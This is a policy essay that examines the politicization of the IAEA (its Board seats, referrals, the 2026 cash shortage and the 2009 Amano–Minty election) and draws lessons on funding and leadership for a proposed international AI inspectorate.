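# Lessons from the IAEA's politicization for a neutral international AI inspectorate

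## How the IAEA is run and what an AI inspectorate would check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It opened in 1957, four years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. It has about 2,500 staff and 180 member states (Di Sario, 2026, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*). Since 2023 AI executives, researchers and politicians have pointed to it as the model for an international body that would check whether states and companies keep agreed rules on artificial intelligence. They often call this body, which does not exist yet, an "IAEA for AI"; here it is called an AI inspectorate.

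The United States, China and the many countries without an AI industry would all have to trust an international AI inspectorate, and the IAEA's record on trust is mixed. Several governments have accused the agency of politicization, meaning that the interests of particular states shape, or seem to shape, the decisions of a technical body. Judging that accusation requires knowing who makes which decisions at the IAEA.

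### The three organs

Under the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, every member sits in the General Conference, which meets once a year and gives each state one vote. The Conference elects part of the Board of Governors and approves the budget and the choice of Director General. It may discuss anything within the agency's scope and make recommendations. It also approves the agency's reports to the United Nations, except reports that a state has broken its obligations under safeguards, the system of declarations, measurements and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Conference, where poorer states hold the majority, therefore has no vote on whether a state is in breach.

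That vote belongs to the Board of Governors, 35 member states that supervise the agency between Conferences. No member has a veto, and the Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. Setting the size of the budget requires a two-thirds majority.

The secretariat consists of the international staff, including inspectors, and is led by a Director General whom the Board appoints for four years. The Statute bars the Director General and the staff from taking instructions from anyone outside the agency, and members promise not to try to influence them. But the same article puts the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board. The staff are therefore much better protected from any one government than from a majority of governments acting through the Board.

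The IAEA secretariat has more freedom to act in safeguards than in any other area. Hibbs (2017), in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, attributed this to the binding safeguards agreements that states have signed, mostly under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The detailed terms of these agreements limit the inspectors but also free them from daily bargaining. Nuclear safety lacks a comparable legal basis. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the secretariat proposed that states formally commit to hosting safety reviews, but powerful states defeated the proposal.

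### Who sits on the Board

States join the Board by designation or election. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The IAEA divides the world into eight areas, and the Board also designates the most advanced member from any area that has none of those ten. This currently yields 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms: five from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, one each from South East Asia and the Pacific and from the Far East, and two from areas that vary. An elected state cannot be elected again for the following term, but a designated state can return every year, as the United States, Russia and China do.

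Developing countries objected to this arrangement before the agency opened. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board drawn from the agency's archives, quotes India's delegate warning in 1956 that domination by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. By the late 1960s even the United States described the designated seats as "11 de facto permanent members". In 1977 African states made up 23% of the membership (25 of 109) but held 15% of the Board's seats. When the United States responded that technical advancement and financial support should count alongside geography, Bangladesh said it had discovered "a new definition of equitable geographical distribution".

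The Board grew from 23 seats to 35. The General Conference approved a further enlargement to 43 in 1999, but it has not yet taken effect. Besides the usual ratifications, the enlargement requires a list that assigns every member to an area, and 90% of those voting in both the Board and the Conference must accept that list. Some members belong to no area and so cannot sit on the Board. There were 12 of them in September 2026, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), the summary that the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published with the study.

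The founders reserved seats for technically advanced states because the agency needed their material and experts. But a state with a reserved seat has little reason to vote to dilute it, and Mayhew's seventy years of minutes suggest that the seat formula an AI inspectorate starts with will be very hard to change.

### From inspector to Security Council

The IAEA Statute lays down a short path for bad news:

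1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred and, if so, calls on the state to put it right.
4. The Board reports the matter to all members, to the UN Security Council and to the UN General Assembly.
5. If the state still does not act, the Board may cut off agency assistance and ask for the return of materials. The General Conference may suspend a persistent violator, but only if the Board recommends it.

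The Statute makes most of these steps mandatory by using the word "shall". Governments have discretion at the third step, because the duty to report covers only non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred", and they make that finding by vote. They have also treated the fourth step as a separate choice. The Board declared Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. The gap was longer the second time, with a finding in June 2025 and a referral on 9 September 2026. The Statute sets no deadline, so the majority can delay a referral to use it as a bargaining tool. That may be good diplomacy, but it makes the process look less technical.

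The September 2026 resolution passed by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored it, and China, Russia and Niger voted against it. It imposed no new sanctions. Only the Security Council can do that, and Russia and China hold vetoes there.

If an AI inspectorate relied on the Security Council in this way, permanent members could block enforcement. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, pointed to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has the same reliance. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but stricter enforcement stalled in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. Russia was protecting an ally, whereas in an AI case the United States and China could each protect itself, since both are permanent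 members.

### What critics mean by politicization

The word covers at least four complaints, and evidence that would settle one of them may have no bearing on the rest.

One risk is dependence on funders. Members pay dues on a fixed scale modelled on the UN's, but the agency may also accept voluntary money, and a body that is short of cash, as the IAEA was in 2026, has reason to keep its largest payers content. Another risk is biased leadership, because a Director General may owe the job to particular governments or hope for their help in getting the next one. The current head, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, launched a bid in 2025 to become UN Secretary-General while still running the agency, as Di Sario noted.

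Tainted evidence can mislead even honest inspectors. Under the IAEA Statute, each member should hand over information that would help the agency "in the judgement of the member", so each state chooses what to share. A state with a large intelligence service can pass on evidence against a rival and withhold evidence against a friend, and the inspectors may have no way of knowing what was withheld.

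The rules can also be unequal, even when the inspector and the evidence are sound. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) and obliges every other party to accept safeguards. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and have nuclear weapons. A state that joined and now faces inspectors can reasonably ask why the burden falls on it.

Iran's reaction to the September 2026 vote combined several of these. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Iran's mission in Vienna called the text another "political resolution". The foreign ministry spokesperson, Esmaeil Baghaei, objected that the resolution demanded compliance without acknowledging the US and Israeli attacks of June 2025, which Tehran considers the main reason inspectors cannot reach the sites. IntelliNews also reported his point that about a third of the Board had opposed the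 text or withheld support. These objections are all aimed at the Board, and in one sense the charge of politics is trivially true, because Board members are governments and governments vote politically. Neither the objections nor the vote count settles the harder questions of whether the inspectors' reports were accurate and whether the Board would have treated a Western ally in the same position the same way.

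The resolution's sponsors, by contrast, commended the agency's "professionalism and independence" in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (Kitsell, 2025), a statement to the Board on behalf of Britain, France, Germany and the United States. But in 2005 the Bush administration tried to deny Mohamed ElBaradei a third term as Director General because it considered him too soft on Iran, and it dropped its opposition only when it found no support. In 2007 Israel's deputy prime minister, Shaul Mofaz, called for ElBaradei's dismissal for much the same reason.

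Criticism from both sides is weak evidence that an international agency is balanced, though defenders of such bodies like to cite it. Both sets of critics could be right if the agency was too lenient under one Director General and too reliant on Western intelligence under another. The criticism does show that governments judge the agency's neutrality largely by whether its findings suit them. An AI inspectorate should therefore expect accusations of bias however well it behaves, and it needs procedures it can point to in response.

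### What an AI inspectorate would check

The proposal in its current form dates from May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate. On 22 May Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how companies deploy and secure their models. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave aside questions such as what an AI may say. They did not say who would pay for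 it, appoint its head or vote on its findings.

Later proposals differ in detail, but inspectors would check roughly three kinds of things. The most tangible is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Wasil described plans to monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium. Chips are physical objects that come from a small number of suppliers, so inspectors could count them, but they could not tell from a count what the chips are doing.

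An agreement might cap the compute that anyone may use for a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests research into power monitoring because early results indicate that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. Power monitoring is attractive for a neutral inspectorate because it reveals little about how a company trains its models.

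Inspectors would learn the most about a model's dangers by testing the finished model, but they would also learn the most about what their hosts want to hide. To find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, inspectors have to use it, probably with its safety restrictions removed.

Elisabeth Röhrlich, the IAEA's historian, observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous use lay, and that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. She doubts that uranium has a clear line, which some sceptics cite as its difference from AI. If she is right, an AI treaty would have to negotiate its thresholds, as the nuclear one did.

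### Two differences from uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the standard objections to doing so: AI has uses across the whole economy, software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology moves fast. Most of these objections concern whether inspection would work, but two differences between nuclear technology and AI matter more for whether anyone would think it fair.

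An AI inspectorate would mostly inspect the United States and China, because the most advanced developers are there. The NPT, by contrast, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, so its strongest members mostly watch others undergo inspection. The United States and China would also be the main source of qualified inspectors and probably major funders. Critics of the IAEA usually complain that strong states use it against weak ones. For an AI inspectorate, that might matter less than the United States and China each suspecting the other of having captured it.

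That suspicion has a precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it. One work in Hatz's review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not accept as fair any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. A compute cap agreed while one side was ahead could look like an attempt to lock in that lead.

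The Lowy Institute article argues that states without frontier AI labs make better inspectors, because a state with its own labs could go easy on them or use inspections to spy on rivals' methods. It suggests Australia, but concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see a US ally as neutral. Few countries may have both the necessary skills and enough political distance from the rivals.

The second difference is that in AI, private companies hold the secrets. Röhrlich notes that states largely controlled the risky nuclear technologies in the mid-1950s, whereas industry drives AI. IAEA staff must already keep industrial secrets, but an AI inspector who examines a training run may see the methods that make a company valuable. A leak could help a competitor as well as a foreign government. A firm may therefore resist inspectors whom its own government has agreed to admit, and the government may welcome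 the excuse to keep them out.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which is an inspectorate. The Secretary-General praised the step in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*. The following June the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, an account from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe.

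Calls for international oversight of AI grew in the autumn. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body. Altman briefed the Security Council the next day. In November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with international oversight to keep humanity in control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Guterres has little leverage, however. Major powers increasingly bypassed the UN during his decade in office, according to CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026).

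The United States and China, the two powers that matter most, have been discussing AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control.

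Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six states and ten companies endorsed on 9 November. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Britain wants to go further during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Its proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The compact is a plan for a negotiation that has not produced a text.

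Many people doubt that an AI inspectorate will be created. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, called an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), mainly because he thought verification was practically impossible. He gave three reasons: states may classify their most advanced work, the technology has a vast number of users, and developers can build it into many kinds of civilian and military systems. This is a strong argument against the comprehensive ban Kozyulin had in mind, but a weaker one against a limit on the largest training runs, which need big data centres and a great deal of electricity. However, nobody has yet shown at scale that inspectors could police such a limit.

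Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is also sceptical. In July 2026 he told RIA Novosti (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026) that he was no great supporter of what some call AI governance, and asked how anyone could put Russian, Chinese and American algorithms "in one bag" and pretend to govern them. He preferred common criteria and direct work with the leading companies, similar to how the IAEA works with Rosatom, although Rosatom is owned by the Russian state.

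## Who pays: the IAEA's cash shortage of 2026

Dependence on funders is the easiest charge of politicization to check because the IAEA publishes its budget and its members debate it on the record. In June 2026 Director General Rafael Grossi warned the Board that the agency had enough cash to operate only until mid-August. The main cause was late payment by the United States and China, the two states an AI inspectorate would spend most of its time inspecting.

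### Three streams of money

The regular budget pays for permanent staff and most inspections. It comes from assessed contributions, the dues that every member must pay. The Technical Cooperation Fund pays for projects that help members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power. Contributions to it are voluntary, and many developing countries resent that. Extrabudgetary contributions are also voluntary, and the donor often chooses what they are for. Some governments lend staff instead of money and keep paying their salaries.

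The IAEA, in *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), planned for €758.9 million in 2026:

| Stream | Plan for 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | €442.1 million | 58% |
| Technical cooperation programme | €129.1 million | 17% |
| Extrabudgetary money still to be raised | €187.6 million | 25% |

The technical cooperation figure includes €35.0 million in extrabudgetary gifts. The agency has no guarantee of the money in the last line, and it labels that work "unfunded" in its budget. Altogether, about two-fifths of the plan depends on money that no member has to pay.

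Safeguards receive the largest share of the dues, but the dues do not cover their full cost. The verification programme gets €172.4 million from the regular budget and needs another €51.3 million from donors, or 23% of its total. It relies on donors most for large investments, where dues supply €1.0 million and the agency hopes donors will give €11.1 million. Dues cover a smaller share of nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material from theft and sabotage, than of verification. They provide €7.3 million, and the agency must find another €43.0 million elsewhere.

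### How the agency divides the dues

The IAEA bases its scale of contributions on the one the UN uses for its regular budget. *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the base rate of the largest payer, the United States, at 25%, compared with 22% at the UN, and leaves the 21 lowest payers at the UN minimum of 0.001%. It multiplies all other UN rates by about 0.962 so that the total comes to 100%. China pays 20% at the UN, so its base rate is about 19.2%, and the United States and China together account for a little over 44%.

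The agency then calculates the safeguards part of the bill separately, because poorer members get partial relief from it, known as shielding. Members agreed to phase out shielding from 2006. The last group of shielded states now pays 88% of its base rate towards safeguards and, on the agreed timetable, should reach the full rate in the early 2030s. A member of this group whose base rate is 0.1% pays about €152,000 towards safeguards in 2026 instead of €172,000. The 32 members that never had shielding make up the difference.

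Developing countries would have a better case for shielding from inspection costs at an AI inspectorate than they have at the IAEA, since most of them have no frontier AI to inspect. But shielding them would shift more of the bill to states with large AI industries, making the inspectorate even more dependent on the governments it inspects.

IAEA members must pay their dues by 1 January, or within 30 days of the Director General's request if that is later. According to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026), the only sanction for missing the deadline is that a member loses its vote once it is more than two years in arrears. A government can therefore keep the agency short of cash for most of two years while still voting on its budget and findings.

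### Zero growth and voluntary safeguards

The agency needs gifts because its richest members decided to hold down the dues. Carlson and Tilemann (Tilemann was chief of staff to two Directors General) trace this to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of major Western contributors. In the 1980s the group began to press UN bodies for "zero real growth", which lets a budget rise only with prices. It later moved to "zero nominal growth", under which the budget does not rise at all and inflation reduces its value every year.

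The IAEA secretariat proposed raising the 2026 and 2027 budgets only to cover price increases, by 3.8% a year. Members insisted on zero nominal growth, with no increase even for prices, which cut €51.0 million from the proposal over the two years. Staff costs make up 74% of the operating budget, so the agency has little else to cut. In May, the EU (2026) warned the agency's budget committee that successive freezes amount to real cuts and cannot continue without harming the agency's work, but it then supported the budget "in the spirit of consensus".

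The IAEA cannot respond to a freeze in dues by inspecting less, because safeguards agreements are legally binding and the amount of nuclear material under them keeps growing. It turned to donors instead. Carlson and Tilemann write that some of the governments that had insisted on frozen dues then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. The United States has long been a large donor, and China has become a significant one.

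Voluntary contributions can bias what an inspectorate buys and which problems it studies first, even if they don't bias its measurements. A camera bought with American money records the same thing as one bought with dues. But while all 35 Board members can vote on the regular budget, only governments with money to spare can add to it. In an AI inspectorate, a donor might fund tools that detect unreported training runs on the chips its rival uses, but not on the chips it uses itself. The inspectorate's work would then be lopsided even if every test result were accurate.

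### The money runs short

The agency had already had a cash shortage in 2023, which ended when members paid their dues the following year. By 21 November 2025 Grossi was again reporting a serious liquidity situation, and the EU (2025) replied that all its own members had paid in full. When the 2025 accounts closed, members owed €124.2 million in dues. The EU (2026) put this at nearly a third of the year's assessment and called the increase unprecedented. The agency had spent 99.8% of its regular budget that year, so it had almost no savings to fall back on.

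The IAEA's cash reserve, the Working Capital Fund, was too small to help much. In May 2026 the budget committee discussed the secretariat's proposal to raise the fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million. The EU agreed to the target but expected members to settle the details in 2027. Even the larger fund would have covered less than a third of the unpaid dues.

Grossi gave the mid-August warning at the Board meeting of 8–12 June. The EU (2026) responded there that more than half of the members, including some with the largest dues, had not yet paid. Carlson and Tilemann wrote that the United States and China together account for 45% of the budget and that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. They also reported Grossi's warning that without significant payments the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations.

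The IAEA kept working past August, but on 9 September Carlson and Tilemann still described the crisis as ongoing. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described financial trouble at two nonproliferation agencies that the State Department itself credits with advancing US security, very probably the IAEA and the OPCW. It is unclear how much cash the IAEA held by December, and the larger reserve was still only a proposal.

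Carlson and Tilemann call the delays "bullying behaviour" that may distort the agency's priorities. That is plausible, but they give no example of a programme or finding that changed because of them. An example is hard to construct for 2026, because the two late payers took opposite sides in the Board's September vote on Iran and the agency could not have pleased both. The damage to trust is easier to see. A government that receives an unwelcome report from an inspectorate with only a few weeks of cash left will suspect that someone used money to influence the findings.

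The OPCW ran into the same problem a few months later. By mid-October the United States had paid about 20% of its 2026 dues, according to ПРАЙМ's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), which cited the Washington Post. On 23 November the organisation's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, attributed most of the gap to the United States. Dallafior planned to pause operations in December, and the organisation may have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The OPCW (2025) had recognised the "negative consequences" of late payment in its budget decision a year earlier. The United States has no obvious objection to destroying Syrian chemical weapons, so this looks more like a general reluctance to pay than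 pressure over a particular finding.

The UN itself was in much the same position. Its finance chief said at the start of July that it had no cash beyond August, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). China still owed about $430 million of the $635 million due from it that year, and the United States owed about $2 billion from earlier years. The two countries' records differ at the UN's food and agriculture agency, the FAO. Its *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025) shows that China had paid in full by 30 November 2025, when the United States owed $90.3 million and a further €58.3 million. China may pay only some agencies late, or the difference may simply be one of timing.

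### An illustrative calculation

A little arithmetic shows how far a different design would help. The figures are illustrative. Suppose an inspectorate spends the same amount every month and two large members, who owe 45% of the dues, pay nothing. Everyone else pays in January. With a reserve worth one month of spending, the money lasts

0.55 × 12 + 1 = 7.6 months,

which takes it to the middle of August. The match with Grossi's forecast is partly luck, since many smaller members were late too and the IAEA's reserve was below one month.

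Now suppose that the treaty caps the two large members at 15% each and that the inspectorate starts with a six-month reserve. If both withhold everything, the money lasts

0.70 × 12 + 6 = 14.4 months.

The inspectorate is therefore still open when the next January's dues arrive. If the other members pay again, it can run for almost 23 months in total, nearly as long as the IAEA lets a debtor keep its vote.

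Most of the gain comes from the larger reserve, which alone would extend the 7.6 months to 12.6. The cap alone would extend them to 9.4. This helps, because members pay for a reserve once, while a cap shifts costs onto others every year.

### Ways to fund an AI inspectorate

A cap would still be worth having, because it limits the damage one government can do and may also reduce the arrears. The US Congress decided in 1994 to pay no more than 25% of UN peacekeeping costs, but the UN charges the United States 26.15%. The gap has driven the growth of a peacekeeping debt that had reached $2.95 billion by September 2026, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which cites a study by the Congressional Research Service. Charging a rate that a legislature will not accept mostly produces debt. Even an accepted rate does not guarantee payment, since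 the United States also owes money to the FAO, where its share is 22%.

A cap that cut the combined share of the United States and China from 45% to 30% would raise all other members' dues by about 27%, or €66 million a year on a budget the size of the IAEA's. Most of that would fall on rich US allies. Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Italy already pay 26% of the FAO's dues. Beijing could fairly object that the cap had replaced American money with money from US allies. To answer that objection, the inspectorate would need larger contributions from countries outside the US alliance system, such as India, which pays 1.1% of the UN's dues and paid this year's share in February.

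Payment in advance deals with lateness more directly. If each year's dues had to arrive before the year began, the inspectorate would plan inspections around money it already held and would have months of warning if a member refused to pay. Members would have to pay twice in the first year, and the rule would be awkward for legislatures that vote money one year at a time. It also needs a penalty that takes effect sooner than the IAEA's. Stiffer penalties may not be enough. The World Trade Organization's sanctions tighten the longer a member is in arrears, but it still planned to cut its spending by about 10% after the United States fell behind again (Le Poidevin, 2026, *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears*). The inspectorate should at least keep what it does not spend. Until this summer, the UN had to credit members for unspent budget even when the money had never arrived.

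An endowment would give the inspectorate the most independence. Members would pay in a large sum at the start, and the inspectorate would live on the returns. If it drew 4% a year, it would need about €4.3 billion to match what the IAEA's dues provide for verification, and about €11 billion to match the IAEA's whole regular budget. Governments that have not yet agreed on a €37 million reserve for the IAEA are unlikely to find such sums for a new body. The money should also be held where neither the United States nor China can freeze it, and the fund could not reasonably own shares in the companies under inspection.

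A levy on compute is attractive because the inspectorate's income would grow with its workload. Large data centres might pay a fee based on how many advanced chips they hold, or AI companies might pay according to what they spend on training. The IAEA offers little precedent, since it expects to recover only €1.5 million under safeguards agreements in 2026, about a third of one percent of its regular budget.

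The levy risks letting companies capture the inspectorate. If the inspectorate depended on a fee per chip, it would lose income whenever it enforced a limit on chips. A handful of companies would supply most of the money, and they could threaten to build in countries outside the agreement or lobby over the rate each time it came up for renewal. They would also have the staff and data to win technical arguments about what counts as taxable compute. The inspectorate would still depend on the United States and China, since most of these companies are American or Chinese and their governments could stop them from paying. A formula written into the treaty would reduce the companies' bargaining power, especially if governments collected the money and passed it on without naming the companies. Even then, the levy should only supplement the dues.

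Gifts from companies would be worse, because a company can stop giving. The IAEA already says it will look for private finance and "non-traditional donors". This does little harm to its neutrality when the money goes to cancer care, but the private donors with the most money and the most interest in an AI inspectorate would be AI developers.

Voluntary money from governments is less dangerous if it goes into a common pool and donors cannot choose how it is spent. But donors often give in order to make that choice. The IAEA's nuclear security work relies on gifts for 85% of its planned resources, and governments would probably give less to a pool if they could not direct its spending. A pool could reasonably pay for training inspectors from poorer countries or for research on monitoring methods, because a bad year for donations would slow that work without stopping inspections.

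The IAEA's experience suggests that an AI inspectorate should pay for every inspection from compulsory dues, collect no more than about 15% of those dues from any one state, and hold six months' spending in reserve before it begins work. Voluntary contributions should go into a common fund and never be earmarked for inspections of a particular state.

### Paying without control

One objection is that large payers will not fund what they cannot influence, and there is a good deal of evidence for it. The newsletter writer casquebleu points out in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* that the United States has withheld UN dues since 1980, sometimes with conditions attached. In August 2026 the Trump administration told Congress that it planned to pay $850 million of about $5 billion owed to the UN. Amiri and Lee (2026) described this in *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion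 it owes* as the administration's largest payment since it demanded sweeping reforms in exchange for continued support. The combination of frozen dues and generous gifts also suggests that governments prefer to pay for things they have chosen.

However, influence has not made payment reliable. The United States got the resolution on Iran that it wanted from the IAEA Board and still paid late. If the largest payers fail to pay on time whether or not they get their way, an inspectorate loses less by refusing them control than the objection implies.

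Governments that fund an inspectorate have a legitimate interest in how it spends their money. They can approve the total budget, appoint outside auditors and ask why an inspection cost what it did. As funders, they should have no say over which data centre the inspectors visit next. This separation is harder to maintain in practice, because a Board that dislikes an inspection can cut the inspection budget. Fixing that budget for several years at a time would help.

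An AI inspectorate would also show each of its two main payers what the other is building, a benefit that most UN bodies do not offer. That might make them more willing to pay, but the United States gets a similar benefit from IAEA inspections in Iran and still did not pay its dues on time. Both powers are likely to be most generous before the agreement takes effect, when each still wants the other's signature. The treaty could therefore make payment into the reserve a condition of its entry into force, so that neither side gets inspectors into the other's data centres until both have paid.

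## Who leads: the 2009 election and Rafael Grossi's 2026 campaign

A government that cannot control an inspectorate through its budget may still influence it by choosing who runs it. The Director General of the IAEA hires the staff, directs the inspectors and passes their reports to the Board. Member states contested the post for more than three months in 2009. Rafael Grossi, who held it in 2026, was campaigning that year to become UN Secretary-General.

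### How the Board chooses

The IAEA Statute sets no limit on how many four-year terms a Director General can serve. The first, an American named Sterling Cole, served one term from 1957. The next two, both Swedes, stayed much longer: Sigvard Eklund for 20 years and Hans Blix for 16.

The Statute would let the Board appoint a Director General by simple majority, but the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require two-thirds and treat governors who abstain as not voting. A candidate therefore needs at least two votes in favour for every vote against. On a full Board of 35, 12 governors voting against a candidate can block the appointment, because the candidate would need 24 votes in favour and only 23 governors remain.

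Developing countries tried to change the system in 1990. The Philippines proposed a maximum of two consecutive terms, and the IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991) records the Board's debate. The Philippine delegate complained that every head so far had come from one of two Western countries, blamed this partly on unlimited reappointment, and wanted the post to rotate among regions. France refused to support any limit, and Poland saw no reason why a Director General should not serve several terms. Most of the governors whom the chairman consulted did not want to commit themselves years before a vacancy. In June 1991 the Board agreed only on a timetable, under which governments nominate candidates early in the year and the Board decides in June. An incumbent who is willing to continue automatically becomes a candidate.

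The Philippines was partly wrong about term limits, since an Egyptian, Mohamed ElBaradei, became the next head in 1997 without any limit in force. But incumbents have kept their advantage. Every Director General since 1961 has served more than one term.

The failed US attempt to deny ElBaradei a third term in 2005 shows that even the largest funder cannot remove an incumbent without allies on the Board. It also shows a problem with reappointment, because the United States, which disliked his handling of Iran, was seeking votes against him while he was reporting on Iran. He kept his job, but a less popular head might have changed the tone of a report under the same pressure.

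### Amano against Minty

ElBaradei did not seek a fourth term. For the 2009 election, Japan nominated its ambassador in Vienna, Yukiya Amano, and South Africa nominated Abdul Samad Minty. Industrialised countries supported Amano, as Arab News reported, while much of Minty's support came from developing countries. The Swiss ambassador thought the candidates differed mainly on "how political the Agency should behave", according to a US diplomatic cable released by WikiLeaks (2009). Amano stressed technical excellence and service to members, while Minty saw himself as an activist who would build bridges between North and South.

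The figures below for the main ballots come from World Nuclear News' *Amano in the frame for IAEA leadership* (2009), the IAEA (2009) and two cables from the US mission in Vienna, one on the March vote and WikiLeaks' *IAEA/DG Race* (2009).

| Date | Ballot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Choice between the two | Amano 23, Minty 12 |
| 27 March | Amano, yes or no | 22 yes, 12 no, 1 abstention |
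| 27 March | Minty, yes or no | 15 yes, 19 no, 1 abstention |
| 9 June | Straw poll with five candidates | Amano 20, Minty 11, Luis Echávarri (Spain) 4, others 0 |
| 2 July | Choice among three | Amano 20, Minty 10, Echávarri 5 |
| 2 July | Run-off, held three times | Amano 23, Minty 12 each time |
| 2 July | Vote to name a leading candidate | Amano 23, Minty 12 |
| 2 July | Amano, yes or no | 23 yes, 11 no, 1 abstention |

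Amano won on the last ballot with 23 votes, the same number that had fallen short that morning, because one of Minty's twelve supporters abstained. With eleven votes against him, Amano needed only 22 for a two-thirds majority. The abstention in March had made no difference because it came from Amano's side and still left twelve votes against him.

The ballots were secret, but the US mission believed that Russia and Spain had joined Minty's supporters in the run-off only to block Amano. If so, the split was not purely between rich and poor countries. Japan's incoming ambassador likewise argued that Amano could not have reached 23 votes without support from the South. Amano's supporters still feared a challenge the next day and planned speeches against it. ElBaradei reportedly told senior staff to support his successor whatever they had thought of him as a candidate. The General Conference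 approved the appointment in September, and the Board reappointed Amano by acclamation in 2013 and again in 2017.

The two-thirds rule is meant to produce a head most members can accept, and over time it seems to have done so here. But it did not require either camp to accept the other's candidate. On an AI inspectorate's board, a two-thirds majority could elect a head opposed by China and all its partners, or by the United States and its allies.

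### The leaked cables

In September 2009, before taking office, Amano met the US ambassador. According to the mission's cable, also in the WikiLeaks (2009) collection, he said he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, from senior appointments to the handling of Iran. He added that he would need to make concessions to the Group of 77, the coalition of developing countries, which "correctly required him to be fair-minded and independent". In July he had told the Americans that he owed his election to strong support from the United States, Australia and France.

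The cable is weaker evidence of bias than its best-known phrase suggests. It is a US diplomat's paraphrase of a private conversation, and the US mission had worked for Amano's election, so it had good reason to tell Washington that the effort had been worthwhile. Amano also had reason to please a government whose money and cooperation he would need. He had not yet supervised any inspections, so the cable cannot show that he altered a finding. When the cable became public in late 2010, Amano declined to discuss it but insisted that his work on Iran was factual and objective, according to Fox News' *UN nuke chief attacks Iran's lack of cooperation*.

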